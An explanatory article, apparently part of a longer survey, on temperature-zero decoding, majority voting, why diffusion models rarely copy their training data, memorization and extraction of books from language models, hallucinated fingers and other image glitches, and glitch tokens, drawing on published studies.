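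### Temperature zero is repeatable, nearly, but not truthful

People often set the temperature to zero when they want facts. They may be hoping for the same answer every time or for a true one, but a consistent answer isn't necessarily true.

At temperature zero, a model comes close to giving the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

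The texts differ because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in their scores decides which one ranks first, and everything after that point may differ. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

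Small differences like these can change a test result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME problems varied with a standard deviation of up to 9 percent, and this variation nearly disappeared when the calculations used more digits.

The hope for a true answer is mistaken. Suppose a model has no idea when somebody was born. It gives 3 March a probability of 1 percent and divides the rest evenly among the other 364 dates. At temperature zero it names 3 March every time, with nothing to show that this was barely ahead of the alternatives. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies, the answer will be right 1 percent of the time for questions like this. Sampling at temperature 1 would be right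 about 0.3 percent of the time. So greedy decoding is the better bet, but it is wrong 99 times out of 100, and only an answer such as "I don't know" would avoid the falsehood. (The texts about Feynman show the reverse: the wording varied, but both versions of his birthplace are true.)

Sampling adds errors when the model's top answer is right. If the model gives the correct answer to a factual question a 70 percent probability, greedy decoding always gets it right, but sampling gets it right 91 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, 70 percent at 1 and 52 percent at 2. If a less likely answer is correct, greedy decoding is always wrong, while sampling is sometimes right. The effect of temperature on a test score therefore depends on the test's questions.

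This may explain why published results seem to disagree. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and some small models lost over 60 percent of their accuracy. But it tested each model only on questions that model had already answered correctly, so accuracy had little room to rise. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) put all 1,094 of its knowledge questions to four recent open models at temperatures 0 and 1. The share of questions with complete answers changed by no more than 0.46 percentage points. For one model, it was 16.00 percent at temperature 1 and 15.81 percent at temperature 0, so removing the randomness still left about 84 percent of the questions without complete answers.

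The largest of these tests, Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), asked 35 open models questions about documents they were given, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Roig generated the documents from a database of invented facts so that a program could check every answer. Some questions were about people and things that appear in none of the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60 percent of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and the least fabrication in 47 percent.

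Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, reads too much into the second figure when he concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. He compares zero with the best of three other settings, and if temperature made no difference, zero would come first only about a quarter of the time. With the shortest documents, temperature also mattered much less than the choice of model. A given model's accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

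His evidence on loops is stronger. With documents of about 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B kept generating text until it hit the length limit in 14 percent of responses at temperature 0 and 2 percent at temperature 1. Nearly every model with this problem had it worst at temperature 0.

### Comparing several samples

Sampling also lets a user draw several answers to the same question and keep the most common one, a method researchers call self-consistency or majority voting. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem 40 percent of the time and six different wrong answers 10 percent of the time each. A single sample is wrong 60 percent of the time, but a vote over enough samples is almost always right. The vote finds the answer the model reaches most often, by counting all the sampled chains of reasoning that end in it. Greedy decoding follows a single chain of likely tokens,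 which may end in a different answer.

If a model gives one wrong answer 50 percent of the time and the right answer 40 percent of the time, voting over many samples cuts the chance of being right from 40 percent, the chance with a single sample, to almost zero.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers match. He drew eight answers per problem from eight open models, for a total of nearly 75,000. Two of the models, from the Qwen3 family, can run with or without a written chain of reasoning, so he could compare each model's answers in both modes. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 38 percent of the time without reasoning and 51 percent with it. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten of his comparisons.

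Voting over eight samples instead of using one still removed about a quarter of the errors on those 500 problems, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning made the remaining errors more alike, but it also left fewer problems on which the vote could go wrong. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting answers by how confident the model seemed, and none reliably beat simply counting the answers.

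Majority voting works less well on harder questions. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Bahuguna in which it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of a set of difficult science questions for one model and 66 percent for another. Voting should have this effect wherever the model's most likely answer is wrong.

Disagreement between samples can also warn the reader that an answer may be false. If a model gives ten different birthdays in ten attempts, the reader has good reason to believe none of them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that raising the temperature to produce more disagreement does not reliably improve this warning, since some of the extra variation is unrelated to whether the answer is false.

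Some errors don't vary between samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 further samples are all wrong and all have the same meaning. According to Althoubi, the study tested a detector that looks for disagreement in meaning between samples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

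## Why do models not simply copy their training data?

A diffusion model learns to restore pictures from noise, and its training loss penalises every difference between the restored picture and the original. For any finite set of training pictures, the model with the lowest possible loss can generate only those pictures. Real diffusion models generate new images, so something must keep training from reaching that minimum.

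### A perfect denoiser copies

A diffusion model removes noise by following the score, the direction that raises the image's probability fastest. The score is ∇ log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of noisy images at the current noise level.

Suppose the training set consists of n pictures, μ₁ to μₙ, and developers add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Any noisy picture x started out as one of the n, so p is a mixture of n Gaussian bell curves, each with a training picture at its centre. The score of this mixture has an exact formula:

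s(x) = (Σ wⱼ μⱼ − x) / σ²

The weight wⱼ is the probability that x started out as picture j. The sum Σ wⱼ μⱼ is therefore an average of the training pictures, weighted by how likely x is to have come from each one. This average is the best guess at the clean picture, and the score points from x towards it.

Suppose two training pictures have a single pixel each, with brightness 0 and 10, and a noisy picture has brightness 6. If the noise level σ is 10, the noise could easily have moved either value to 6, so the picture with brightness 10 gets a weight of 52 percent and the best guess is 5.2. At σ = 3 the weight is 75 percent and the guess is 7.5. At σ = 1 the weight is over 99.99 percent and the guess is practically 10.

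Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop in which the closer the image gets to one training picture, the more weight that picture has and the harder the score pulls the image towards it, until the image is an exact copy. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, show that when images have many pixels, one training picture comes to dominate the score abruptly. At low noise, a single picture accounts for nearly the whole score, and a tiny change to x can change which picture that is.

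A stronger optimiser cannot solve the problem either. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the true score, that of the distribution the pictures came from, does not minimise the training loss. The copying score always has a loss at least as low. For data that fall into well-separated groups, the gap between the two losses stays large unless the number of training pictures grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (roughly, pixels).

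Language models would also reach their lowest training loss by copying their training data. Most long contexts occur only once in that data, so the loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 1 to the continuation that followed each of them.

### Too small to store everything

One explanation is that the networks lack the capacity to copy. According to *Provable Separations*, a network must grow with the number of training pictures to represent the copying score, but a compact network can represent the true score.

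Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, using artificial data whose true distribution they knew. They calculated the training loss of a model that used the true distribution and of a model that stored as many training examples as its size allowed and ignored the rest. They predicted that a trained model would start copying once it was large enough that storing examples gave the lower loss, and their experiments closely matched this prediction.

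Real image networks, though, often have enough capacity to copy their training data. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained networks with about 500 million parameters on as few as 2,048 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The smallest training set had one colour value for about every 80 parameters. On the smaller sets, the networks generated only copies of training images by the end of training, but they had generated new images earlier.

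### Copying starts late

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long this earlier phase lasts. They took between 128 and 32,768 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and shrank them to 32 by 32 grey pixels. At intervals during training, they had the model generate 10,000 faces and counted the copies. They classed a face as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training photograph as from the second nearest.

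Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copies appeared only after roughly 300 steps per photograph, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 2.4 million for 8,000. Between these two points, the model generated good faces without copying. Doubling the network's width halved both times, so a larger network starts copying sooner but also learns to generate good faces sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues also find that beyond a certain dataset size, which depends on the network's capacity, copying never begins, however long training lasts.

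Favero and colleagues also found that the training time before copying starts grows in proportion to dataset size. Their model trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images produced no copies if they stopped training when its loss on unseen images began to diverge from its training loss. They saw the same pattern in a text diffusion model trained on up to 262,144 characters of Wikipedia.

Another of their experiments gives the best evidence of what a network learns before it copies. They trained two models on sets of 2,048 celebrity faces with no photographs in common, and started both from the same random noise. For a while the two models generated nearly identical faces, so what they had learned by then can't have depended much on which photographs each had. Once copying began, the faces diverged as each model's output moved towards its own training set.

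Both teams explain the delay by the order in which neural networks learn. Networks tend to fit smooth functions before jagged ones. The true score is fairly smooth, whereas the copying score changes sharply around every training picture. A network needs far longer to fit these sharp changes when there are more pictures.

Copying starts later with a larger dataset even when each photograph has been repeated the same number of times. In the runs where Bonnaire and colleagues used batches of up to 512 photographs, repetition could explain the delay. Copying began after 300 steps per photograph, so each one had gone through training about 150,000 times, and a larger dataset takes longer to reach that number. But when they trained on the whole dataset at every step, each photograph had the same number of repetitions at a given step whatever the dataset's size, and copying still started later with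 more photographs.

Later evidence complicates this a little. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, varied the batch size from 16 to 128 and found that doubling it halved the number of steps before copying. Copying therefore began after about the same number of passes through the data, as the repetition account would predict. They used smaller batches and a different optimiser than the earlier study, so the two results may not conflict, but the role of repetition isn't fully settled.

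The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, can also prevent copying. In 2025, Marion and Wu found with two colleagues that the minimum corresponding to perfect copying is usually very sharp, like a narrow pit, and that gradient descent cannot settle in it if its steps are too long. In their newer experiments, however, higher learning rates improved the images well before training had settled, which that theory does not cover.

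### New images are not always good images

Marion and Wu distinguish two qualities that people often combine under the word "generalization". *Novelty* means the output does not copy the training data, and *fidelity* means it matches the true distribution. Output can have either quality without the other, since pure noise has perfect novelty and copies of training images have high fidelity.

To study both, they trained models with 3 million to 201 million parameters on the first 2,048 to 16,384 images of CIFAR-10. This range was hard to find because a model trained on very few images soon starts copying but never generates good images, while one trained on a large dataset generates good images but would take impractically long to start copying.

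More training images delayed copying and improved fidelity. Larger models started copying sooner, but their best images before that point were better. The ratio of model size to dataset size therefore can't by itself explain both copying and fidelity.

In Marion and Wu's experiment, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again, a shape known as double descent. Before running it, they had expected the distance to fall until copying began and then rise. During the rise, the training loss was low, but the model's images as a group were far from the real ones. The same happened whether they measured the distance to the training images or to test images, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. They checked whether the model learned coarse and fine details at different speeds, found no meaningful pattern, and left the cause open. One of Bonnaire and colleagues'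 charts also shows double descent, but Marion and Wu did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

The experiment also showed that the usual measures of image quality can miss copying. They compare generated images with real ones as whole collections. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 are very similar as collections, so a model that copies one half will also score well against the other. The scores against training and test images stayed nearly equal throughout, even as the model went from producing new images to copying its training images.

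Marion and Wu consider it largely settled why practical diffusion models do not memorize their training data: copying takes training time proportional to the size of the dataset, and developers stop long before that. The supporting measurements used at most tens of thousands of images, so applying the explanation to web-scale datasets is a plausible extrapolation. The explanation also concerns the dataset as a whole, and Zhou and colleagues note that a model can still memorize individual pictures that are repeated in the dataset or lie far from all the others.

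### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli worked out how convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, make images that were never in their training sets. The timing of copying explains little about this process.

Such networks have two restrictions. *Locality* means that the score at a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. *Equivariance* means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies. Image borders weaken equivariance because a patch at the edge looks different. Kamb and Ganguli derived the score that comes closest to the ideal one under these restrictions. The formula is almost the same as before, but the weights now apply to patches. Each weight is the probability that the patch around a given pixel came from a particular training patch.

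Equivariance alone would add little variety, since the model could produce only shifted copies of its training images. Locality allows much more, because distant parts of a picture don't affect each other's scores and can move towards different training images. With both restrictions, any patch of the new image can come from any position in any training image. The result is a mosaic in which each pixel matches the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

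Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. An ideal denoiser could generate only these two. But if the network processes patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the rule is only that each pixel must match the majority colour of its own patch. A single black pixel on white breaks this rule, since eight of the nine pixels in its patch are white. A vertical black stripe two pixels wide satisfies it, because every pixel in the stripe has six black pixels in its patch. On a 32-by-32 grid whose edges wrap around, vertical stripes alone give about 4.9 million permitted images.

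The theory also predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. Their abstract reports medians of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching network on each of four datasets. The detailed results are slightly lower for two of them, at 0.90 for CIFAR-10 and 0.93 for FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The formula needs no training, but Kamb and Ganguli fitted its patch size, which shrinks as generation proceeds, to each trained network.

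This shrinking explains the familiar problem of extra limbs in generated pictures. Late in generation, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide. Parts of the image farther apart than that turn into sleeves or trouser legs independently, so nothing keeps the total at two. The trained networks produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same mistakes from the same noise.

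Most leading image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other and so violates locality. For one such model trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that can only copy. The model often seemed to turn the mosaic into a coherent object on a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli have no full theory of how attention does this, and they did not test large models that work from text prompts.

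A strictly local network could still produce new images however long it trained. The networks of Favero and colleagues did eventually copy, but they contain attention layers, so they are not strictly local. Even without attention, the U-Net that Kamb and Ganguli tested can in principle take in the whole image, so its locality comes partly from training. In practice, architecture probably shapes what new images look like, while the length of training largely determines whether a model produces them.

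### Influence without copies

A model can treat its training images differently from unseen ones even when it copies none of them. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorization. When they added the same amount of noise to training and unseen images, diffusion models restored the training images more accurately. The gap was widest at intermediate noise levels, and it grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets.

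It also grew when Kaiser and Kollmann gave the model more specific labels. They sorted CIFAR-10 into increasingly fine groups and trained a new model for each version. A narrow label matches fewer training images, so it works somewhat like a smaller dataset. They regard text prompts as an extreme case of narrow labels, although they tested only models that take class labels.

With longer training, the predictions of the finished image that the models made during generation became more similar to both training and unseen images, but the similarity to training images grew faster. A count of exact copies would miss this difference, so a copy rate of zero doesn't show that a model's predictions are equally close to the images it trained on and to others from the same source.

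### Why repeated text is memorized

Most passages in a training set occur once or a few times, but a famous quotation may occur thousands of times. After "Four score and seven years ago", nearly every document continues with Lincoln's next words. The entropy at that point is close to zero, so even a model that learned only the true frequencies would reproduce the line. Storing the line also lowers the loss on unseen documents that quote it. Storing a passage that occurs only once mainly helps predict that passage, and it uses capacity that could improve predictions elsewhere.

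Capacity limits memorization more strictly here than in the image experiments. Storing Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens exactly would take about 3.4 trillion bits, at the estimated entropy of 1.69 nats (about 2.4 bits) per token. Its 70 billion parameters hold 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits each, so Chinchilla could not have memorized all its training text even if it had used its full capacity to do so.

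In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found evidence that repetition affects what models memorize. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce text from only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. The seven largest models they tested, trained by four different companies, had all memorized the same two areas of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that appear widely online.

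Memorization depends on the model as well as on repetition. Larger models usually memorize more, and newer versions of Meta's Llama memorize more than older ones of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 to 6 percent for two models of similar size from other companies. The most memorized books are often popular ones, which is consistent with repetition increasing memorization, but outsiders can't count how often a company's training data contained each book.

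### How much of a book can a model reproduce?

A model has memorized a passage if its parameters store it in some form. Researchers can rarely inspect this directly, so they look for extraction, where the model outputs the passage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the usual minimum for claiming extraction. A model could produce a short phrase like "two cups on the table" without having seen it before, but a long match is very hard to explain by chance.

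Cooper and colleagues gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They multiplied the probabilities of each token, so even 90 percent per token gives only about 0.5 percent for the whole passage. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

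They tested 200 books on 14 models with openly available weights. For Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6 percent of random passages from its training collection of books met the threshold. It had memorized less than 2 percent of most of the 200 books, but much more of a few. This table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* lies in passages that each of three models would reproduce with at least the stated probability. Both books were in the training data of all three models.

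| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

These figures are for separate short passages, each with the correct text before it. Cooper and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B use beam search to continue *Harry Potter* from its first few words. The model had memorized the book so thoroughly that the most probable text was the book itself, and it produced all 304 pages with only small differences, such as formatting and an occasional missing line.

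Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*, measuring how much of a book each chatbot reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. The highest shares for the same *Harry Potter* novel were 95.8 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent for Grok 3 and 4.0 percent for GPT-4.1. The figures cannot be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized, because the team used different settings for each and did not try to extract the maximum. A low figure can also mean that the safeguards worked.

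The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less. *Harry Potter* was again an exception. However, they recovered nearly all of two copyrighted books and two public-domain books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They notified the four companies and waited 90 days before publishing, and their method still worked on some of the systems afterward.

Higher reported figures rest on weaker evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that models given additional training could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper, who worked on both of the book studies above, objects that this total includes matches of only five words. The researchers collected the matches from about 100 times as much generated text as each book contained. If a five-word phrase appeared once in that text, they counted it everywhere it occurred in the book. Their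 prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which may have revealed some of the wording, and they did not run the same test on books the models could not have memorized. Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. He also thinks additional training could plausibly reveal a great deal of hidden memorization, but he does not think the 85 to 90 percent figure measures it.

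A model's reproduction accuracy varies from text to text, because the same parameters can copy some texts and produce new wording for others. Llama 3.1 70B can recite *Harry Potter* almost perfectly from its opening words, but when given 50 tokens of *Sandman Slim*, which was also in its training data, it nearly always continues with different text.

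## What goes wrong outside the training data?

A diffusion model that does not copy its training pictures has to fill the space between them, and some of what it puts there could never occur in the real data. Researchers call an input or output out of distribution if the training distribution is very unlikely to produce it. Image generators can produce out-of-distribution output, such as a hand with seven fingers, even if their training pictures contain nothing of the kind. Language models more often get into trouble when the input is out of distribution, for example when a user asks about a person who doesn't exist. (They also make errors on ordinary questions, for separate statistical reasons.)

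### Samples between the clusters

Real data often come in clusters, or modes, with almost nothing in between. Aithal and colleagues found that diffusion models sometimes generate samples in these gaps, and they named the effect mode interpolation.

Their simplest dataset was 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3. Each curve had a standard deviation of 0.05, so practically no real point lies between 1.3 and 1.7. They trained a diffusion model on these numbers and drew 100 million samples from it, a small fraction of which fell in the gaps between the curves.

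The score, which is the direction and strength of the push on a noisy sample, explains how samples end up between 1 and 2. For these data, the true score is about −189 at 1.49, a hard push towards 1, and about +189 at 1.51, an equally hard push towards 2. A neural network has trouble learning such an abrupt jump and learns a gentler slope instead. The push is weak in the middle of that slope, so a sample that drifts there late in generation may still be there when the process ends.

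Aithal and colleagues tested this by generating samples with the true score, which they could calculate exactly, instead of the network's estimate. The interpolated samples disappeared. This is the best evidence for their account, because the score was the only thing they changed.

Adding training points or denoising steps reduced the number of stray samples. When the team moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and the cluster at 2 than between the clusters at 1 and 2. In a second experiment, with 100,000 points in 25 clusters on a square grid, stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. The team then rotated the grid into a diamond, so that clusters at the same height were no longer nearest neighbours, and found no samples on the horizontal lines between them.

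### From numbers to fingers

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 images of triangles, squares and pentagons, none with the same shape twice, yet about 5 percent of its output images repeated a shape. This case is harder to explain, because blending two training images pixel by pixel would give two faint squares, and the model drew two solid ones. The team therefore argues that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. When they plotted the activity of the network's narrowest layer in two dimensions, images with two squares lay between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom.

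The plot is only suggestive, because reducing many dimensions to two can distort which points look close together. The patch mosaics Kamb and Ganguli described would also explain the duplicates, as they explain extra limbs.

Two common explanations for malformed hands were already that hands are anatomically complicated and that ordinary photographs show them small and often hidden behind whatever they hold. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, and it still generated hands with six to eight fingers, so the error can occur without a poor view of the hands. But nobody can calculate the true score for photographs of hands, so the team could not repeat its decisive test. The link to interpolation therefore rests on the resemblance between extra fingers and extra squares.

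### A detector that works best on toy data

At every denoising step, a diffusion model implicitly predicts the finished image. These predictions soon stabilize if the sample is valid, but keep changing if it falls in a gap in the training data. Aithal and colleagues measured the variance of the predictions over a chosen range of steps and discarded the samples with the highest variance.

| Data | Faulty samples removed | Valid samples kept |
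|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The paper's main result, removing more than 95 percent of hallucinations while keeping 96 percent of valid samples, applies only to the artificial data. For the hands, the team labelled about 130 generated images by eye and found the wrong number of fingers in 40. At the rates in the table, filtering would lower the faulty share from 31 to about 10 percent, but it would also discard nearly a fifth of the good hands. The right range of steps also differed between datasets, so a user would have to find it again for each new model.

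Even an imperfect filter can help when models train on each other's output. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on the 25 clusters, trained a second on the first one's samples, and so on. By the twentieth generation the clusters had almost merged into one. Filtering each generation's samples before the next round of training left far fewer stray points than discarding samples at random did.

The detector did much worse in a later test. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) used it to discard 10 percent of generated images. This removed 12 and 18 percent of the hallucinations on two sets of shapes and 9 percent on hands. Discarding a tenth of the images at random would have removed about 10 percent, if the discarded images were not replaced. However, they generated each image in only 25 steps, while Aithal and colleagues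 used 250 for shapes and 500 for hands, so the detector had fewer predictions to compare.

### How the smoothing account has held up

Later researchers have mostly accepted that smoothing causes the stray samples, and several have tried to undo the smoothing. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, aims to sharpen the score between clusters.

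A more direct test is to change the amount of smoothing and count the errors. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, did this with three clusters of numbers. They made the learned score smoother in two ways, by penalising large weights in the network and by using fewer training points, and hallucinations rose both times. They also proved a lower bound on the probability density that a model assigns to a point outside the real data:

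p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

Here δ is the distance from the real data, C is the lowest density at the edge of the data, S is the largest size of the score, and L is how fast the score can change. The bound is always above zero, and a smoother score (a smaller L) raises it. The bound is a minimum, so the actual number of hallucinations may be far higher.

The link was weaker for photographs of hands, where the error in the learned score accounted for only 44 percent of the variation in the number of hallucinations.

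In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models on shapes, on rendered scenes with at most one mug, one apple and one clock, and on about 5,000 photographs of hands. Going from 25 to 100 denoising steps reduced counting errors in the two artificial datasets, as the earlier work would predict, but often failed to help with hands. This suggests that the errors with hands don't arise simply because samples have too few steps to leave the gap.

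### When filling the gap is the right thing to do

The smoothing that produces impossible pictures also helps a model produce new pictures. Chen (2025) showed in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* that when training points are spaced along a straight line, smoothing the score can make a model generate new points between them on the line. These points are valid if real data fill the whole line. Kaiser and Kollmann found something similar with points on a circle, where a denoiser with some simulated error followed the circle more smoothly than a perfect one.

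Triaridis and colleagues give an example in which interpolating between the same photographs of hands can both help and cause errors. Many real skin tones lie between a light hand and a dark hand, so a model that interpolates between them adds variety. But interpolating between two finger positions may produce only hands with the wrong number of fingers.

The training loss can't show whether values missing from the training data are possible. Suppose a training set contains only the values 1 and 2. These could be skin tones, where every value in between is possible, or the number of squares in a picture, where none is. The loss depends only on the model and the training examples, which are identical in both cases, so training would produce the same model. Only more data could help, because a value of 1.5 would eventually appear among the skin tones but never among the numbers of squares.

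Held-out data are of limited use for the same reason. In the second world, no held-out picture lies in the gap, so the loss barely measures what the model does there late in generation. Kaiser and Kollmann also cite a 2026 result by Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which the loss on unseen data kept improving while the generated samples moved closer to the training data. The usual image-quality scores are also of limited help, since Fu and colleagues found that they tracked counting errors only weakly.

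Bhosale and colleagues reduced glitches in generated images without losing valid new ones, which suggests that glitches are not simply a consequence of novelty. They used pictures of chessboards because a program can tell whether a position is legal and whether it was in the training set. They trained on up to 190,000 boards, out of at least 10^44 possible ones, and added a penalty for overly smooth scores. Illegal boards fell from 71 to 56 percent of the output for one type of diffusion model and from 11.7 to 9.3 percent for another. By their breakdown, the share of legal positions that the model had never seen went up.

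So some of the smoothing did harm without contributing anything new. In the team's tests, however, making the penalty too strong increased hallucinations again. A score sharp enough to match the training set exactly would also bring back copying.

Triaridis and colleagues sharpen the score only in chosen directions. At each step, a classifier identifies the category that the unfinished image most resembles, such as the back of a left hand, and the method pushes the image towards that category. This removed 45 percent of the faulty hands and more than 70 percent of the faulty shapes. On ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, the best setting raised the share of generated images that resembled real ones from 53 to 77 percent. However, the share of real images within the model's range fell from 61 to 52 percent, since a method that cannot locate the bad gaps exactly will also close some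 good ones.

### How common are glitches now?

Generated images still go wrong most often in the hands. *ArtifactLens* (2026) lists the most common faults in five collections of flawed generated images, and hands come first in all five. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) also found the most obvious faults mainly in hands and limbs.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, had people inspect 600 images of complicated scenes from Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX. Most viewers found no defect in 136 of the roughly 300 images of objects or scenery (about 45 percent), but in only 18 of the roughly 300 images of people or hands (about 6 percent). The participants were looking for faults, and a casual viewer would probably miss many of them.

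Error rates depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, wrote 500 prompts about gestures, touching and full-body poses. An automated judge found anatomical errors in 42 percent of images from FLUX.1-dev and 87 percent from SDXL, both older open models. The team then trained FLUX on pairs of pictures that differed mainly in one deliberately damaged body part. Its error rate fell to 29 percent, and overall image quality stayed about the same.

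The newest image models do well on older tests but badly on tests designed to defeat them. On GenEval, whose prompts describe a few objects with given colours and positions, recent models score about 90 percent. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 much harder prompts, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro, the best image model tested, met every requirement in 23.9 percent of all tasks and 13.1 percent of those about physical consistency. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a program to draw each picture, reached 40.5 percent overall, though its pictures were less attractive. Most of these failures are possible images that don't match the prompt, such as a picture of 22 dice instead of 23, so they are not hallucinations in the sense of impossible images.

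A generated image can look plausible and still be wrong. In *RS-Gen* (2026), GPT-Image-2 scored 94.9 out of 100 for visual plausibility but 49.4 for accuracy on a test that requires reasoning. Video models have a similar gap. According to *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects, but only 0.69 and 0.68 for physics.

Long scenes with several people are harder still. Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026), in *GTASA*, asked student volunteers whether people or objects in a video appeared, vanished or turned into something else without explanation. Only 18 percent of videos from Veo 3.1 and 13 percent from Wan 2.2 had no such changes. The test was hard to pass because the prompts averaged 153 words and a single objection failed a video. Even among videos from a game engine, which keeps an exact record of every object, only 69 percent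 passed.

### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Even a single token can be unfamiliar input for a language model. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, using a tokenizer built from a separate sample of text. A string that is common in that sample but almost absent from the model's training text gets its own token, but training hardly adjusts the numbers that represent it.

Early in 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found many such "glitch tokens" in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The best known is SolidGoldMagikarp, the name of a Reddit user who posted in a forum where people count upwards together. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat the name, it answered "distribute". Other glitch tokens led to evasions or insults. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the AI company Cohere searched automatically for under-trained tokens and found them in a wide range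 of models, where they typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

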